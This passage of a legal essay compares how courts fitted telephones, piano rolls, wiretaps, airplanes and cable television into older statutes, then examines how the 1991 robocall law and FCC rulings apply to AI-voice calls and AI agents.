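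Werbach's proposal in *Agents, Inc* relies more on incentives. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and a higher tier would offer legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage companies to join. That might work, but limited liability would leave the people an agent harms to bear some of the losses.

The recent attempt to register the owners of ordinary companies is a discouraging precedent for a register of agents. Congress required many companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A register of agents would be easier to enforce where the agent needs something from a regulated business, such as a payment or a phone line. It would add little in the water filter case, since the woman already knows who charged her card. It could help more with scam calls, but the people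 behind them have the most reason to avoid registering.

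## How courts fitted telephones, aircraft and cable television into older statutes

Courts have been applying old laws to new machines since at least 1880, and their rulings offer a way to check the claim that existing law can cope with AI agents. In two of seven well-known rulings (one English, six from the U.S. Supreme Court), judges found that the old wording covered the new technology. In the other five, they found that it didn't, and Congress took between one and fourteen years to respond.

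### The telephone

*Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880) concerned the Postmaster General's monopoly on transmitting telegrams, which Parliament had granted in 1869. The Act's definition of a telegraph covered "any apparatus" that sent messages or other communications by electric signals. At the time, every such apparatus worked by interrupting a current to make clicks in Morse code. The telephone carried a human voice by an entirely new process. Edison's company argued that the Act couldn't apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed it.

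Some of Britain's leading scientists supported the company. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had written a very general definition of "telegraph" for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. In *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*, he swore that he had never meant it to include a telephone. Tyndall endorsed Thomson's statement in *Legal Testimony, John Tyndall, January 28th, 1880*. Another witness, George Foster, added that when Parliament legislated, people did not understand the word "telegraph" to include telephones. A modern American judge looking for the word's ordinary meaning at enactment might have found this testimony persuasive.

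The court held that a telephone was a telegraph. Justice Stephen agreed that Parliament hadn't been thinking of telephones, but thought it had used "language embracing future discoveries" about sending information by electricity. He also relied on the purpose of the telegraph laws. An 1863 Act let telegraph companies open streets and hang wires over roads, and he thought it would be absurd for the Act's powers and duties to depend on how a company sent the information.

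Parliament did not need to rewrite the definition. By 1888 the owners of a newer device, the writing telegraph, were asking to become licensees, according to Hansard. In *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd* (1909), the House of Lords was still working out which private telephone lines the 1869 Act exempted from the monopoly. In 2002 the Court of Appeal applied Stephen's reasoning to decide that a cloned cell was an "embryo", although the Act in that case referred to completed fertilization.

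### Piano rolls and wiretaps

American composers did worse in the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). By 1902 Americans owned at least 70,000 player pianos and similar instruments, and manufacturers were making a million or more perforated paper rolls a year for them. A music publisher sued Apollo over rolls of two songs. The publisher's exclusive rights under the copyright statute included "printing, reprinting, publishing" and "copying" the music, so the case depended on whether a roll was a copy.

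The Court decided that a piano roll wasn't a copy of the music. It defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", and even people skilled in making the rolls couldn't read them as music. Justice Day pointed to other parts of the statute that seemed to assume paper, such as a penalty of one dollar for every infringing sheet. Lower courts had already ruled the same way, and Congress had since amended copyright law several times without mentioning mechanical music, which he took as a sign that it accepted those rulings.

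Justice Holmes accepted the result because of the earlier decisions, but he disliked it. He thought that anything that mechanically reproduced a composer's arrangement of sounds should count as a copy, whether or not a human was continuously involved, and that Congress should widen the statute if it was too narrow for that.

Congress did so the next year in the Copyright Act of 1909, which covered "any form of record" from which someone could reproduce the music. A case note from UIBE (2013), a Beijing university, explains that Congress also introduced a compulsory license, which let manufacturers make mechanical copies in return for a royalty. A court could hardly have invented that arrangement. If the publisher had won in 1908, it could have sought an order stopping Apollo from making the rolls, so the Court's refusal to stretch the word "copy" probably led to a better rule.

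People whose telephones the government tapped fared worse. Federal agents had listened to the calls of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without entering his house or office. Olmstead invoked the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court found no search and no seizure. The majority reasoned, in a passage reproduced by the National Constitution Center, that the agents had used only their hearing and that the wires were no more part of the house than the highways beside them. The official summary of the decision adds that Congress could keep such evidence out of federal trials, but that courts shouldn't do so by giving the Amendment "an enlarged and unusual meaning".

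In 1934 Congress made it illegal to intercept and disclose telephone calls without permission. The Supreme Court didn't change its own reading of the Fourth Amendment until *Katz v. United States* in 1967, 39 years after it ruled against Olmstead. Justice Black dissented in *Katz*, objecting that the Court had until then refused to bring eavesdropping under the Amendment. Justia's *Electronic Surveillance and the Fourth Amendment* notes that the argument Justice Brandeis made in dissent in 1928 eventually became the law. The majority in 1928 didn't read the Amendment generously, though the fact that it is much harder to amend than a statute might have been a reason to do so.

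### A stolen airplane

In 1919 Congress made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. It defined "motor vehicle" to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Read literally, that definition fits an airplane quite well. William McBoyle was convicted of transporting a stolen airplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, and sentenced to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine.

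In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for transporting a stolen airplane under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919. Justice Holmes, writing for the Court, accepted that "vehicle" could mean something that flies, but he reasoned that in everyday speech it means something that moves on land, like everything else on the statute's list. Airplanes were well known in 1919, yet the congressional reports and debates had not mentioned them. Although Holmes admitted that thieves seldom study the statute first, he thought a criminal law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". He would not extend the law on a guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of airplanes.

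The U.S. Congress (1945) added aircraft to the law fourteen years later, defining an aircraft as "any contrivance now known or hereafter invented" for flight. The definition covered future inventions, but only those that fly. The current U.S. Code also covers stolen vessels, which Congress didn't add until 2006.

### Cable television

Early cable companies put antennas on hills and ran wires to homes that couldn't get a good signal. In Clarksburg, West Virginia, about 7,900 of 11,442 households subscribed to one such system for a few dollars a month. The system carried films owned by United Artists, which had licensed them to the television stations but not to the cable company. United Artists sued under the 1909 Copyright Act, which gave it the exclusive right to "perform" the films in public.

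In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a cable company did not "perform" the programs it carried. Both lower courts had ruled for United Artists, and the appeals court had asked how much the cable company did to bring about the viewing. The Supreme Court majority thought this test could make a landlord liable for putting up a shared antenna, or even a manufacturer liable for making television sets. It looked instead at the function cable served. Broadcasters choose programs and send them out, while viewers receive them. The majority grouped the cable company with viewers because it saw a cable system as essentially a good antenna with a long wire.

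The majority wrote that its inquiry "cannot be limited to ordinary meaning and legislative history", because Congress had written the statute before television existed. So a court can be willing to update the meaning of an old word and still decide that a new technology falls outside it.

Cable companies soon began importing signals from much farther away, in one case more than 450 miles. A system in Farmington, New Mexico, carried a Los Angeles station although 113 others were as close or closer. Program owners argued that a company making such choices was acting like a broadcaster. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), because after choosing a station the company simply carried whatever it showed. The majority said that the larger problems "must be left to Congress". Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the majority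 itself had made "an extraordinary excursion into the legislative field".

Congress began revising the 1909 Act in 1955 but didn't finish until 1976. The House passed a bill in 1967, but only after removing the part about cable. In 1968 a new law seemed so close that the government's lawyer initially suggested the Supreme Court wait for it. The 1976 Act redefined "perform" so that even a viewer who turns on a television performs the work being shown, and it gave copyright owners control over transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". It also gave cable companies a compulsory license in return for fees.

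Almost forty years later, a company called Aereo tried to design a service that this language wouldn't cover. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a program, the system assigned her her own antenna, made a copy for her alone and streamed it to her over the internet. Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment, and that a transmission to one person wasn't a transmission to the public. The appeals court agreed that the transmissions were private.

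The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo* (2014). Writing for the majority, Justice Breyer admitted that the statute's words alone didn't make clear who was performing. But he found an "overwhelming likeness" between Aereo and the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover in 1976, and said the technical differences meant nothing to subscribers or broadcasters. Justice Scalia's dissent mocked this as a "looks-like-cable-TV" test that would leave other companies guessing for years. He thought Congress should close any loophole in the law.

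Aereo then asked for the compulsory license that cable companies get. A federal judge refused, and the company went bankrupt. The Court had extended the ban to Aereo by analogy, but Aereo didn't get the license that Congress had attached to the ban. Makar's *After Aereo* describes the continuing disputes over similar services. Bass (2021) discusses Locast, which streamed local broadcasts to much of the country without the owners' consent. Locast relied on an exemption for nonprofits and shut down after losing in court in 2021.

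*Aereo* gives only limited support to the idea that old statutes can govern new technology, because Breyer's argument depended on Congress having rewritten the statute to overturn the two cable decisions. Under the 1909 Act, Aereo would have had a good chance of winning.

### How long the gaps lasted

| Case | Words at issue | New technology | Did the words cover it? | What came next | Legislative lag |
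|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Edison* (1880) | "any apparatus" for sending messages by electric signals | Telephone | Yes | The definition needed no repair | None |
| *White-Smith* (1908) | "copying" music | Piano rolls | No | Copyright Act of 1909 | 1 year |
| *Olmstead* (1928) | Unreasonable "searches and seizures" | Wiretaps | No | Communications Act of 1934 | 6 years |
| *McBoyle* (1931) | "any other self-propelled vehicle" | Airplanes | No | 1945 amendment | 14 years |
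| *Fortnightly* (1968) | "perform" in public | Cable television | No | Copyright Act of 1976 | 8 years |
| *Teleprompter* (1974) | "perform" in public | Cable with distant stations | No | Copyright Act of 1976 | 2 years |
| *Aereo* (2014) | Transmit to the public by "any device or process" | Internet television from individual antennas | Yes | The Act needed no repair | None |

The 1976 Act dealt with both cable decisions, so it makes sense to count it once, from 1968. Counted this way, Congress took a little over seven years on average to respond. The same gap after OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 would end in 2032.

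These figures understate how long Congress took, because they start with the Supreme Court's ruling. United Artists' case began in 1960, sixteen years before the new Act. A federal court first refused to treat perforated music as a copy in 1888, so composers waited 21 years for Congress to act. Having a bill under way doesn't guarantee speed either, since Congress was already revising copyright law both when it dealt with piano rolls in a year and when it took two decades over cable. *Teleprompter* attributed the delay to the "diversity and delicacy of the interests" involved. AI agents affect at least as many industries as cable did, so legislation on them may also be slow.

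Amendments can also become outdated. *Creativity and Innovation Unchained* (Abbott et al., 2017) argues that the basics of copyright suit modern technology well, and that the difficulties come from specific provisions Congress wrote for business problems that no longer exist. This is a reason to write amendments in general terms, as Congress did for aircraft.

### What separated the two groups

The outcomes depended a good deal on wording. Phrases like "any apparatus" and "any device or process" indicate that the technical means aren't important, whereas "copy" suggested paper because the statute was full of references to sheets and editions. Section 5's ban on "unfair" practices is also broad, which should help it cover new technology, and an appeals court applied it to careless data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). But broad wording isn't always enough. McBoyle won even though the statute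 covered "any other self-propelled vehicle", because Holmes read that phrase in light of the cars and motorcycles listed before it.

The prison sentence probably explains McBoyle's case better. In 1908 Holmes had wanted to judge a piano roll by what it did, but in 1931, with a man facing three years in prison, he wanted a clear line. The difference between criminal and civil law doesn't explain the other cases, since copyright owners lost three civil cases and the narrow reading in *Olmstead* helped the prosecution. Still, American judges take fair warning seriously, so a court would probably read a statute more narrowly in a criminal case against the deployer of an AI agent than in a civil one.

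An old statute is also easier to apply when the new technology does the same job as the old one. A telephone sent information along a wire, as a telegraph did, and Aereo delivered live television, as cable did. But it can be hard to decide what to compare the new technology with. In 1968 the justices compared cable with a rooftop antenna and the cable company won, but it might have lost if they had compared cable with a television station. Breyer had an easier task in the 2014 Aereo case because Congress had already decided how to treat cable. Judges have no such guidance for most AI agents. A shopping agent does the job of a personal assistant, but to the shop it may look more like a web browser or a price-scraping bot.

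Judges also considered what existed when the legislature acted. Congress knew about airplanes in 1919 and left them out of its vehicle theft law, and it had long known about music boxes when it passed the copyright laws at issue in *White-Smith*. Nobody can draw the same inference from a law of 1986 or 1991 that doesn't mention AI agents. But if courts rule that an old statute doesn't cover agents, and Congress then amends it without mentioning them, a later court could treat the silence as approval of those rulings, as Justice Day did in 1908.

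### The cases nobody remembers

One objection is that famous cases are a biased sample. Easy questions, such as whether a person can commit fraud by telephone, rarely reach the Supreme Court. The Court tends to choose questions on which judges disagree, and in three of the six American cases it reversed the lower court outright. The count of two to five is therefore very weak evidence of how often old statutes can handle new technology.

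Some statutes were easier to extend, even in disputes that reached a court. In 1903 an appeals court treated a motion picture as a kind of photograph, which the composers' lawyers pointed out in *White-Smith*. In the 1920s courts held that broadcasting a song on the radio was "performing" it, although radio had barely existed when Congress passed the statute in 1909. One of those courts warned against reading statutes so narrowly "as to permit their evasion" through new inventions, as *Fortnightly* recounts. The old word worked well enough for more than twenty-five years before Congress in effect approved those rulings in 1952, when it limited the damages for some infringements by broadcast.

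This objection seems right to me, but the bias also runs in the other direction, because people rarely sue when a statute plainly doesn't cover what happened to them. After McBoyle won, a prosecutor had little reason to charge a boat thief under the same law, so that gap could last until 2006 without producing a famous case. Extensions that once seemed easy can also be disputed later. For example, courts long treated a text message as a "call" under the TCPA, but some judges now disagree.

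Old law probably works for most uses of a new technology, because most of them are familiar conduct. The famous cases are more useful for showing how judges handle close questions and how long people may have to wait for new legislation if a court decides the old statute doesn't apply.

### Software that makes its own choices

Some questions about AI agents closely resemble the ones in these cases. For example, deciding whether a synthetic voice is "artificial" means deciding whether an old word covers a new thing, much like deciding whether a telephone is a telegraph. The same factors should help predict the answer.

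These cases are less helpful when the question is who acted, because a person made the important choices in nearly all of them. Somebody arranged the holes in the piano roll, and McBoyle knew that the airplane was stolen. *Aereo* comes closest to the problem of AI agents, because its system waited for a subscriber to click and then did the rest automatically.

In his dissent, Scalia focused on who was performing the copyrighted work. In his view, a company was directly liable only if it had made some choice aimed at that work. A copy shop isn't directly liable for what its customers choose to copy, but Netflix chooses the films in its catalog. Scalia thought Aereo was like a copy shop that also gives its customers library cards. Breyer allowed that a user's role in choosing the content might matter in other cases.

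Suppose someone asks an AI agent to make a party video with cheerful music, and the agent copies a copyrighted song from a website. Neither the user nor anyone at the company that runs the agent chose the song. Under Scalia's test, the company might escape direct liability unless a court treated the agent's choice as the company's own. A court might well do that by analogy with Netflix, although people at Netflix had put its catalog together. Scalia would normally decide a case like the copy shop's under the rules on secondary liability, which can hold a company responsible for someone else's infringement. Those rules are hard to apply here because it isn't clear that anyone other than the company infringed.

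State-of-mind requirements are even harder to apply to AI agents. The 1919 theft law applied only to a person who moved a vehicle "knowing the same to have been stolen". Suppose a freight company's AI agent books transport for a stolen airplane after reading emails that make the theft obvious, and no employee has seen them. The law has covered aircraft since Congress added them in 1945, but a prosecutor would still have to find a person who knew the airplane was stolen.

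## The robocall law of 1991 and calls made by AI

A person suing over a robocall can recover the TCPA's $500 award without proving knowledge or intent, and so avoids the problem a prosecutor would have with the freight company's stolen airplane. That is one reason the TCPA suits AI agents better than most statutes of its age. Whether an AI agent's voice is "artificial" is one of the easier questions. The harder ones concern texts, calls that the agent answers instead of making, and agents that phone businesses for ordinary customers.

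### What the ban covers and what it costs

The ban is in 47 U.S.C. § 227(b), and the phrase about artificial voices has stood there since the U.S. Congress (1991) passed the original act. How far the ban extends depends on which line rings. This is how subsection (b) of the current U.S. Code treats each kind of line when the caller has no consent and there is no emergency:

| Line called | Artificial or prerecorded voice | Autodialer |
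|---|---|---|
| Cellphone | Banned | Banned |
| Home landline | Banned, unless the FCC has exempted the call | Allowed |
| Emergency line, or a patient's room in a hospital or elderly home | Banned | Banned |
| Any line whose owner pays for incoming calls | Banned | Banned |
| Other business landline | Allowed | Allowed, unless it ties up two or more of a business's lines at once |

The FCC requires written consent for sales calls. If nobody gave it for the water filter company's 10,000 calls, the company faces damages of $500 per call, or $5 million, which a judge could increase to as much as $15 million. Damages apply to each violation, so calling the same households again would double both figures. If one household in a hundred bought a $400 filter, the company would take in $40,000, enough to cover the damages for 80 calls at $500 each.

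Being careful gives a company little protection under subsection (b), which lacks a defense found in subsection (c). Subsection (c) lets people sue over repeated sales calls that break the do-not-call rules, but a company can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures and applied them with due care. If the filter company told its agent to call only people who had consented, and the agent worked from the wrong list, the company would probably still owe $500 a call under subsection (b). Its care would mainly affect whether a judge tripled the award.

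### From recorded clips to cloned voices

The robocall law did not define "artificial or prerecorded voice." In 1991 the phrase plainly covered a machine that played a tape, and presumably a speech synthesizer, since synthesizers already existed. It was less clear whether the phrase covered a machine voice that could respond to the person on the line.

The FCC first faced this question because of soundboards. A soundboard lets a call center worker listen to the person who answers and reply by clicking on recorded clips, so the recording seems to hold a conversation. NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies asked the FCC to rule that the ban didn't cover these calls. Yodel also asked the FCC to excuse its past calls if the ban did cover them. In 2020 the FCC ruled against both companies. It said that having a live worker choose the clips "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition"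 on calling people with a recorded voice.

A soundboard worker listens and picks a reply by hand, which is roughly what a conversational AI agent does with software. So the 2020 ruling had already answered the best argument for exempting AI agents, that an interactive call is more like a conversation with a human than like a recording.

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The FCC agreed in February 2024. In its declaratory ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), known as FCC 24-17, it concluded that the TCPA's restrictions "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices".

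The statute restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC reasoned that a cloned or invented voice is artificial because "a person is not speaking" the messages, and that an AI playing back a recording uses a prerecorded voice. It also relied on the statute's purpose, since Congress had found in 1991 that people considered automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy whatever the message and whoever sent it. It therefore didn't matter that some AI calls might be honest or welcome, and people who want them can consent. Finally, the FCC applied the soundboard ruling that a call stays within the ban even when a live worker chooses the clips, and concluded that software imitating a live worker couldn't take a call outside the ban either.

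The conclusion depends almost entirely on the first step, which is hard to fault. An English speaker in 1991 would surely have called a computer-produced voice artificial. The argument about purpose is a little weaker, because people hated robocalls partly because nobody was there to answer them, and an AI caller can answer. Still, nobody who filed comments with the FCC opposed its conclusions. Courts may no longer have to accept the FCC's reading, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had expressed a similar view before the FCC did. In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), it described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence".

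Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's note, points out that the FCC presented the ruling as a clarification of existing rules and put it into effect at once. If the FCC was only explaining what the statute had always meant, then AI calls from 2023 were illegal too, and a company that made them could be sued. According to an FCC news release (2024), state attorneys general could previously go after the scam behind an AI call, and could now also treat the use of the AI voice as illegal in itself.

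The FCC referred to "current" technologies because it wanted to avoid a ruling so broad that it discouraged useful advances (LexBlog, 2024). A defendant could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't cover an agent released in 2026, since it isn't the technology of early 2024. That argument would probably fail, because the FCC's reason was that no person is speaking, which is still true of more advanced agents.

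This reasoning causes more trouble for people who use software to speak for them. Someone who can't speak may type each sentence and have a synthetic voice read it aloud. That person chooses every word, but the soundboard worker more or less did too. A strict reading of the ruling could require this person to get consent before calling a friend's cellphone.

### The rules the FCC proposed

The FCC noticed this problem and proposed an exemption for such callers in August 2024 as part of a set of rules on AI calls. It published the proposed rules in a notice with the same title as the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024).

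The main proposals were about disclosure. A company asking for consent to artificial-voice calls would have to say that these might include AI-generated calls, and a similar notice would apply to autodialed texts with AI content. A caller using an AI voice would also have to say so at the start of every call. Existing rules require a robocall to identify the business responsible for it, but not to disclose that the voice is a machine's. The water filter agent could comply with those rules by giving the company's name, and the woman might never find out that she had been haggling with software.

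The FCC couldn't have created this duty through a declaratory ruling, because nothing in the old rules could plausibly be read to impose it. But the FCC did have a good argument that Congress wanted it to write new rules. Its notice quotes Senator Hollings, who told the Senate in 1991 that the FCC had "flexibility to consider what rules should apply to future technologies".

Defining an AI-generated call was harder. The FCC proposed a definition that covered any tool that produces a voice or text with "computational technology or other machine learning", which seems broad enough to include a speech synthesizer from the 1980s. The agency asked whether this definition was too broad, and whether it needed one at all, since the statute already covered artificial voices.

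Comments closed in October 2024, and the proposals seem to have stalled. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reviews the FCC's actions on robocalls from 2024 to May 2026, and its discussion of regulating AI calls mentions only the February 2024 ruling. Congress hasn't enacted similar rules. A House bill, the QUIET Act, would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human, and would double the maximum penalties for some AI impersonation. As of May 2026, neither chamber had held a hearing on robocalls since the current Congress began in January 2025.

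### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls and said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. The FCC adopted its ruling on AI voices twelve days after the calls. The ruling mentions them only in a footnote, and the FCC didn't need it to punish Kramer, although the two events are often told as one story.

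The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, not under the TCPA's ban on artificial voices. The two laws are easy to confuse because both are in 47 U.S.C. § 227. The 2009 act forbids sending false caller ID "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Kramer's calls falsely displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, so the fine would have been just as lawful if he had hired a human impressionist.

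The FCC accused Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, of breaking a third set of rules. Phone companies have to authenticate caller ID by digitally signing each call with a grade that shows how far they trust the number, and Lingo had given Kramer's calls the top grade. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more thoroughly. The authentication rules came from the TRACED Act of 2019 and apply whether the voice is human or AI-generated. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system checks only how a call travels and can't detect whether anyone will use AI once it connects.

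New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the vote was only a straw poll, since the national party hadn't sanctioned it, and that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden, who wasn't on the ballot. This defense was about the words "vote" and "candidate" and had little to do with AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell whether these arguments persuaded them.

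The FCC could have applied the TCPA's robocall ban to Kramer's calls to cellphones without settling anything about AI. The calls played a recording, so the voice was prerecorded even if one doubted that it was artificial. The FCC had previously fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman $5,134,000 for violating the TCPA. In 2020 they sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. But the FCC has long let noncommercial callers play recordings to home landlines without consent, so some of the voters Kramer called at home may have had no claim based on the lack of consent.

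The New Hampshire case is therefore weak evidence that AI calls needed new law. The most useful statute dealt with false phone numbers, and Congress passed it before anyone could clone a president's voice cheaply. The case is better evidence that old laws can fail to cover the harm when nobody spoofs a number. The FCC would have found it much harder to punish fake Biden calls made to landlines from the caller's real number.

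The FCC can fine robocallers, but it has to ask the Justice Department to go to court to collect the fines. Of nine robocall cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, the department actively pursued collection in two, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many illegal callers are also abroad, where even a statute that clearly covers AI voices is hard to enforce.

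### Texts, videos and dialing machines

The *Trim* decision, which supported the FCC's position on AI voices, also limits the ban. Trim had received mass marketing texts and argued that they used a prerecorded voice because "voice" can mean any way of expressing something. The Ninth Circuit held that a voice has to be a sound, so a silent text doesn't have one, even if the law treats the text as a call. The voice ban therefore doesn't cover an AI chatbot that only types, however human it seems.

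In January 2026, the same court considered a text message that included sound. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, the committee had texted a man a video that contained a recorded voice. The court ruled for the committee, reasoning that the statute forbids making or initiating a call with such a voice, and that the committee hadn't done that because the voice would play only if the man started the video himself.

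Callers may try to extend *Howard* to calls that a human begins. A company could have a human say hello, hand the call to an AI agent ten seconds later, and argue that it hadn't initiated the call with an artificial voice. *Howard* seems a poor fit for this argument, because the man in that case could have chosen not to play the video, while someone who answers the phone hears the agent whether they want to or not. But the argument isn't absurd, since the court did care about how the communication began.

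Texts might still break the law if the sender used an autodialer, but *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) mostly closed off that possibility. Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about logins to an account, although he had never had one. Facebook's system had stored his number and texted it automatically, which the Ninth Circuit thought made it an autodialer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers, so storing Duguid's number wasn't enough. The justices noted that Duguid's reading would turn ordinary smartphones into autodialers. When he objected that their reading left the law out of date, they answered that his quarrel was with Congress.

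Under these cases, the water filter company's liability under the robocall ban depends, oddly, on whether its agent speaks or texts. If the agent phones 10,000 people without consent and invents a discount, the company faces at least $5 million in damages. If it texts the same invented discount to the same people, working from a purchased list, the ban doesn't apply, though the do-not-call rules might cover some of the texts and consumer protection law might cover the discount.

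In May 2026 Joe Shields tried to widen the definition by asking the FCC to rule that a texting system is an autodialer if its human operator only clicks "send" on thousands of messages an hour. His objection to token human involvement is fair, but after *Duguid* the system would still need a number generator to qualify, however little its operator does.

The 1991 law bans calls made with an autodialer "or" an artificial voice, so it covers AI-voice calls even when the caller doesn't use an autodialer. The Supreme Court said in *Duguid* that its decision on autodialers did not affect the ban on artificial voices. That ban applies even to a single call dialed by hand to a cellphone. The Congressional Research Service is therefore wrong to say that a scammer's cloned-voice call isn't legally a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialer.

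### Agents that converse, answer or call for a customer

A company whose AI agent converses has one textual argument left, and it applies only to calls to home landlines. For those calls, the statute bans using an artificial voice "to deliver a message", a phrase that doesn't appear in the ban on calls to cellphones. The company could argue that its agent is having a discussion, whose content depends on the person who answers, rather than delivering a message. But the soundboard calls were also discussions in this sense, and the FCC ruled that the statute covers them. And a sales pitch is still a message when the customer interrupts it. The argument would be somewhat stronger for an agent that called to conduct an open-ended interview.

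The law is much clearer on inbound calls. The ban applies to people who make or initiate calls, and the FCC said in its 2024 proposal that the TCPA's requirements don't extend to technology that answers them. If the woman phones the filter company and an AI agent picks up, the company needs no consent, and it faces no risk under the robocall law even if the agent invents the same discount. If the agent calls her back an hour later to close the sale, the company has made a call and needs her consent. Her earlier call doesn't necessarily count as consent, let alone the written consent that a sales call requires.

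This line made sense in 1991, when the aim was to stop machines from interrupting people at home. Someone who dials a company has chosen to talk to it, but not necessarily to software, and an agent that answers can mislead her as easily as one that calls. The TCPA protects her from unwanted calls, but she has to look to other laws for protection from what an agent says during the conversation.

The strangest results come from agents that work for consumers. Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to phone restaurants until it finds a table for six. Most restaurants have business landlines, which the voice ban doesn't cover. But if he has the assistant call twenty plumbers for quotes, it will be calling a trade in which many people run their business from a cellphone. Read literally, the statute covers a call to any cellphone, whoever makes it and whatever it is about, so he or the assistant's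 provider could owe $10,000 unless the plumbers had consented.

A plumber who advertises a phone number has probably agreed, in a way, to calls from a customer's AI assistant. In 1992 the FCC took the view that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect agreed to calls on it. The plumber wants calls from people with leaking sinks, and it seems reasonable to include calls made by their software. The argument would be weaker if the assistant found a private number online or called to argue about a bill.

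The problem is worse for calls to toll-free lines, because the voice ban covers "any service for which the called party is charged for the call", and a company with an 800 number pays for its incoming calls. A subscription business that didn't want AI assistants canceling people's subscriptions could cite those words to demand $500 for every attempt, even though Congress wasn't worried about consumers using robots to call customer service departments. A judge might well look for a way to avoid that result, perhaps by finding that a company that publishes such a number consents to calls from its customers, however they make them.

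The 1991 law covers too much. Congress assumed that a caller with an artificial voice would be a business bothering the public, so it set no minimum number of calls and made no exception for a person who uses such a voice to call a shop. Congress could fix that with a sentence or two. The FCC could fix part of the problem alone, because it may exempt calls to cellphones if they cost the recipient nothing, but that power doesn't extend to toll-free lines.

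### Political calls and the power to exempt

The most important recent test of that power is the Club for Growth's petition, filed on August 31, 2026, to exempt political calls to cellphones from the consent requirement for callers of every party. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), the group called its request a waiver but was also seeking an exemption. The difference matters because a regulator can waive its own rules but can excuse people from a statute only with Congress's permission, which Congress has given here on certain conditions.

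The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains that the group offered to accept the limits that already apply to noncommercial recordings on home landlines. A caller could ring the same line at most three times in 30 days and would have to provide an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list. The group argues that the present rules "chill important political speech" and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. It also points out that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries. But those calls tell people about something they ordered, which most campaign calls don't seem to do.

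Before the petition was filed with a regulator, political callers had sought similar freedom in court. In 2015 Congress amended the ban on robocalls to cellphones to exempt calls collecting debts owed to the federal government. A group of political consultants sued, arguing that favoring debt collectors over campaigns violated free speech, and asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole ban. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Court struck down the debt exemption and left the ban in place.

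Opponents worried about timing as well as volume. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "chaos and deception so close to Election Day". The exemption would cover live conversations as well as recordings. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that an AI system could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information. Laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but someone would have to prove the deception, perhaps across thousands of different conversations, whereas a call made without consent breaks a consent rule whatever is said.

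Nobody in this dispute seems to doubt that the TCPA covers AI voices. The Club for Growth wouldn't need an exemption if the law didn't cover them. But the petition raises doubt about how long that coverage will last. The FCC can't extend the voice ban to silent texts, because Congress didn't write the ban that way, but it can exempt a whole class of AI calls from the consent requirement for cellphones with a single order. This is a drawback of relying on old statutes rather than waiting for Congress, since the protection can change with the commission's majority.

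Loosening the rules isn't always bad for consumers. In September 2026 the FCC's chairman circulated a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). It would let a company treat "stop" as applying to one category of informational robocalls instead of all of them. Someone who is tired of payment reminders may still want fraud alerts about her card. Banks wanted this change, and so did the National Consumer Law Center, on the condition that people could still easily stop all the calls.

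The political petition had no such agreement behind it. Replies to the FCC's request for comments were due on October 19, fifteen days before the midterm elections. The petition was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index, and there is no sign that the FCC granted it before the elections.

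## Who decides what an old statute means after Loper Bright

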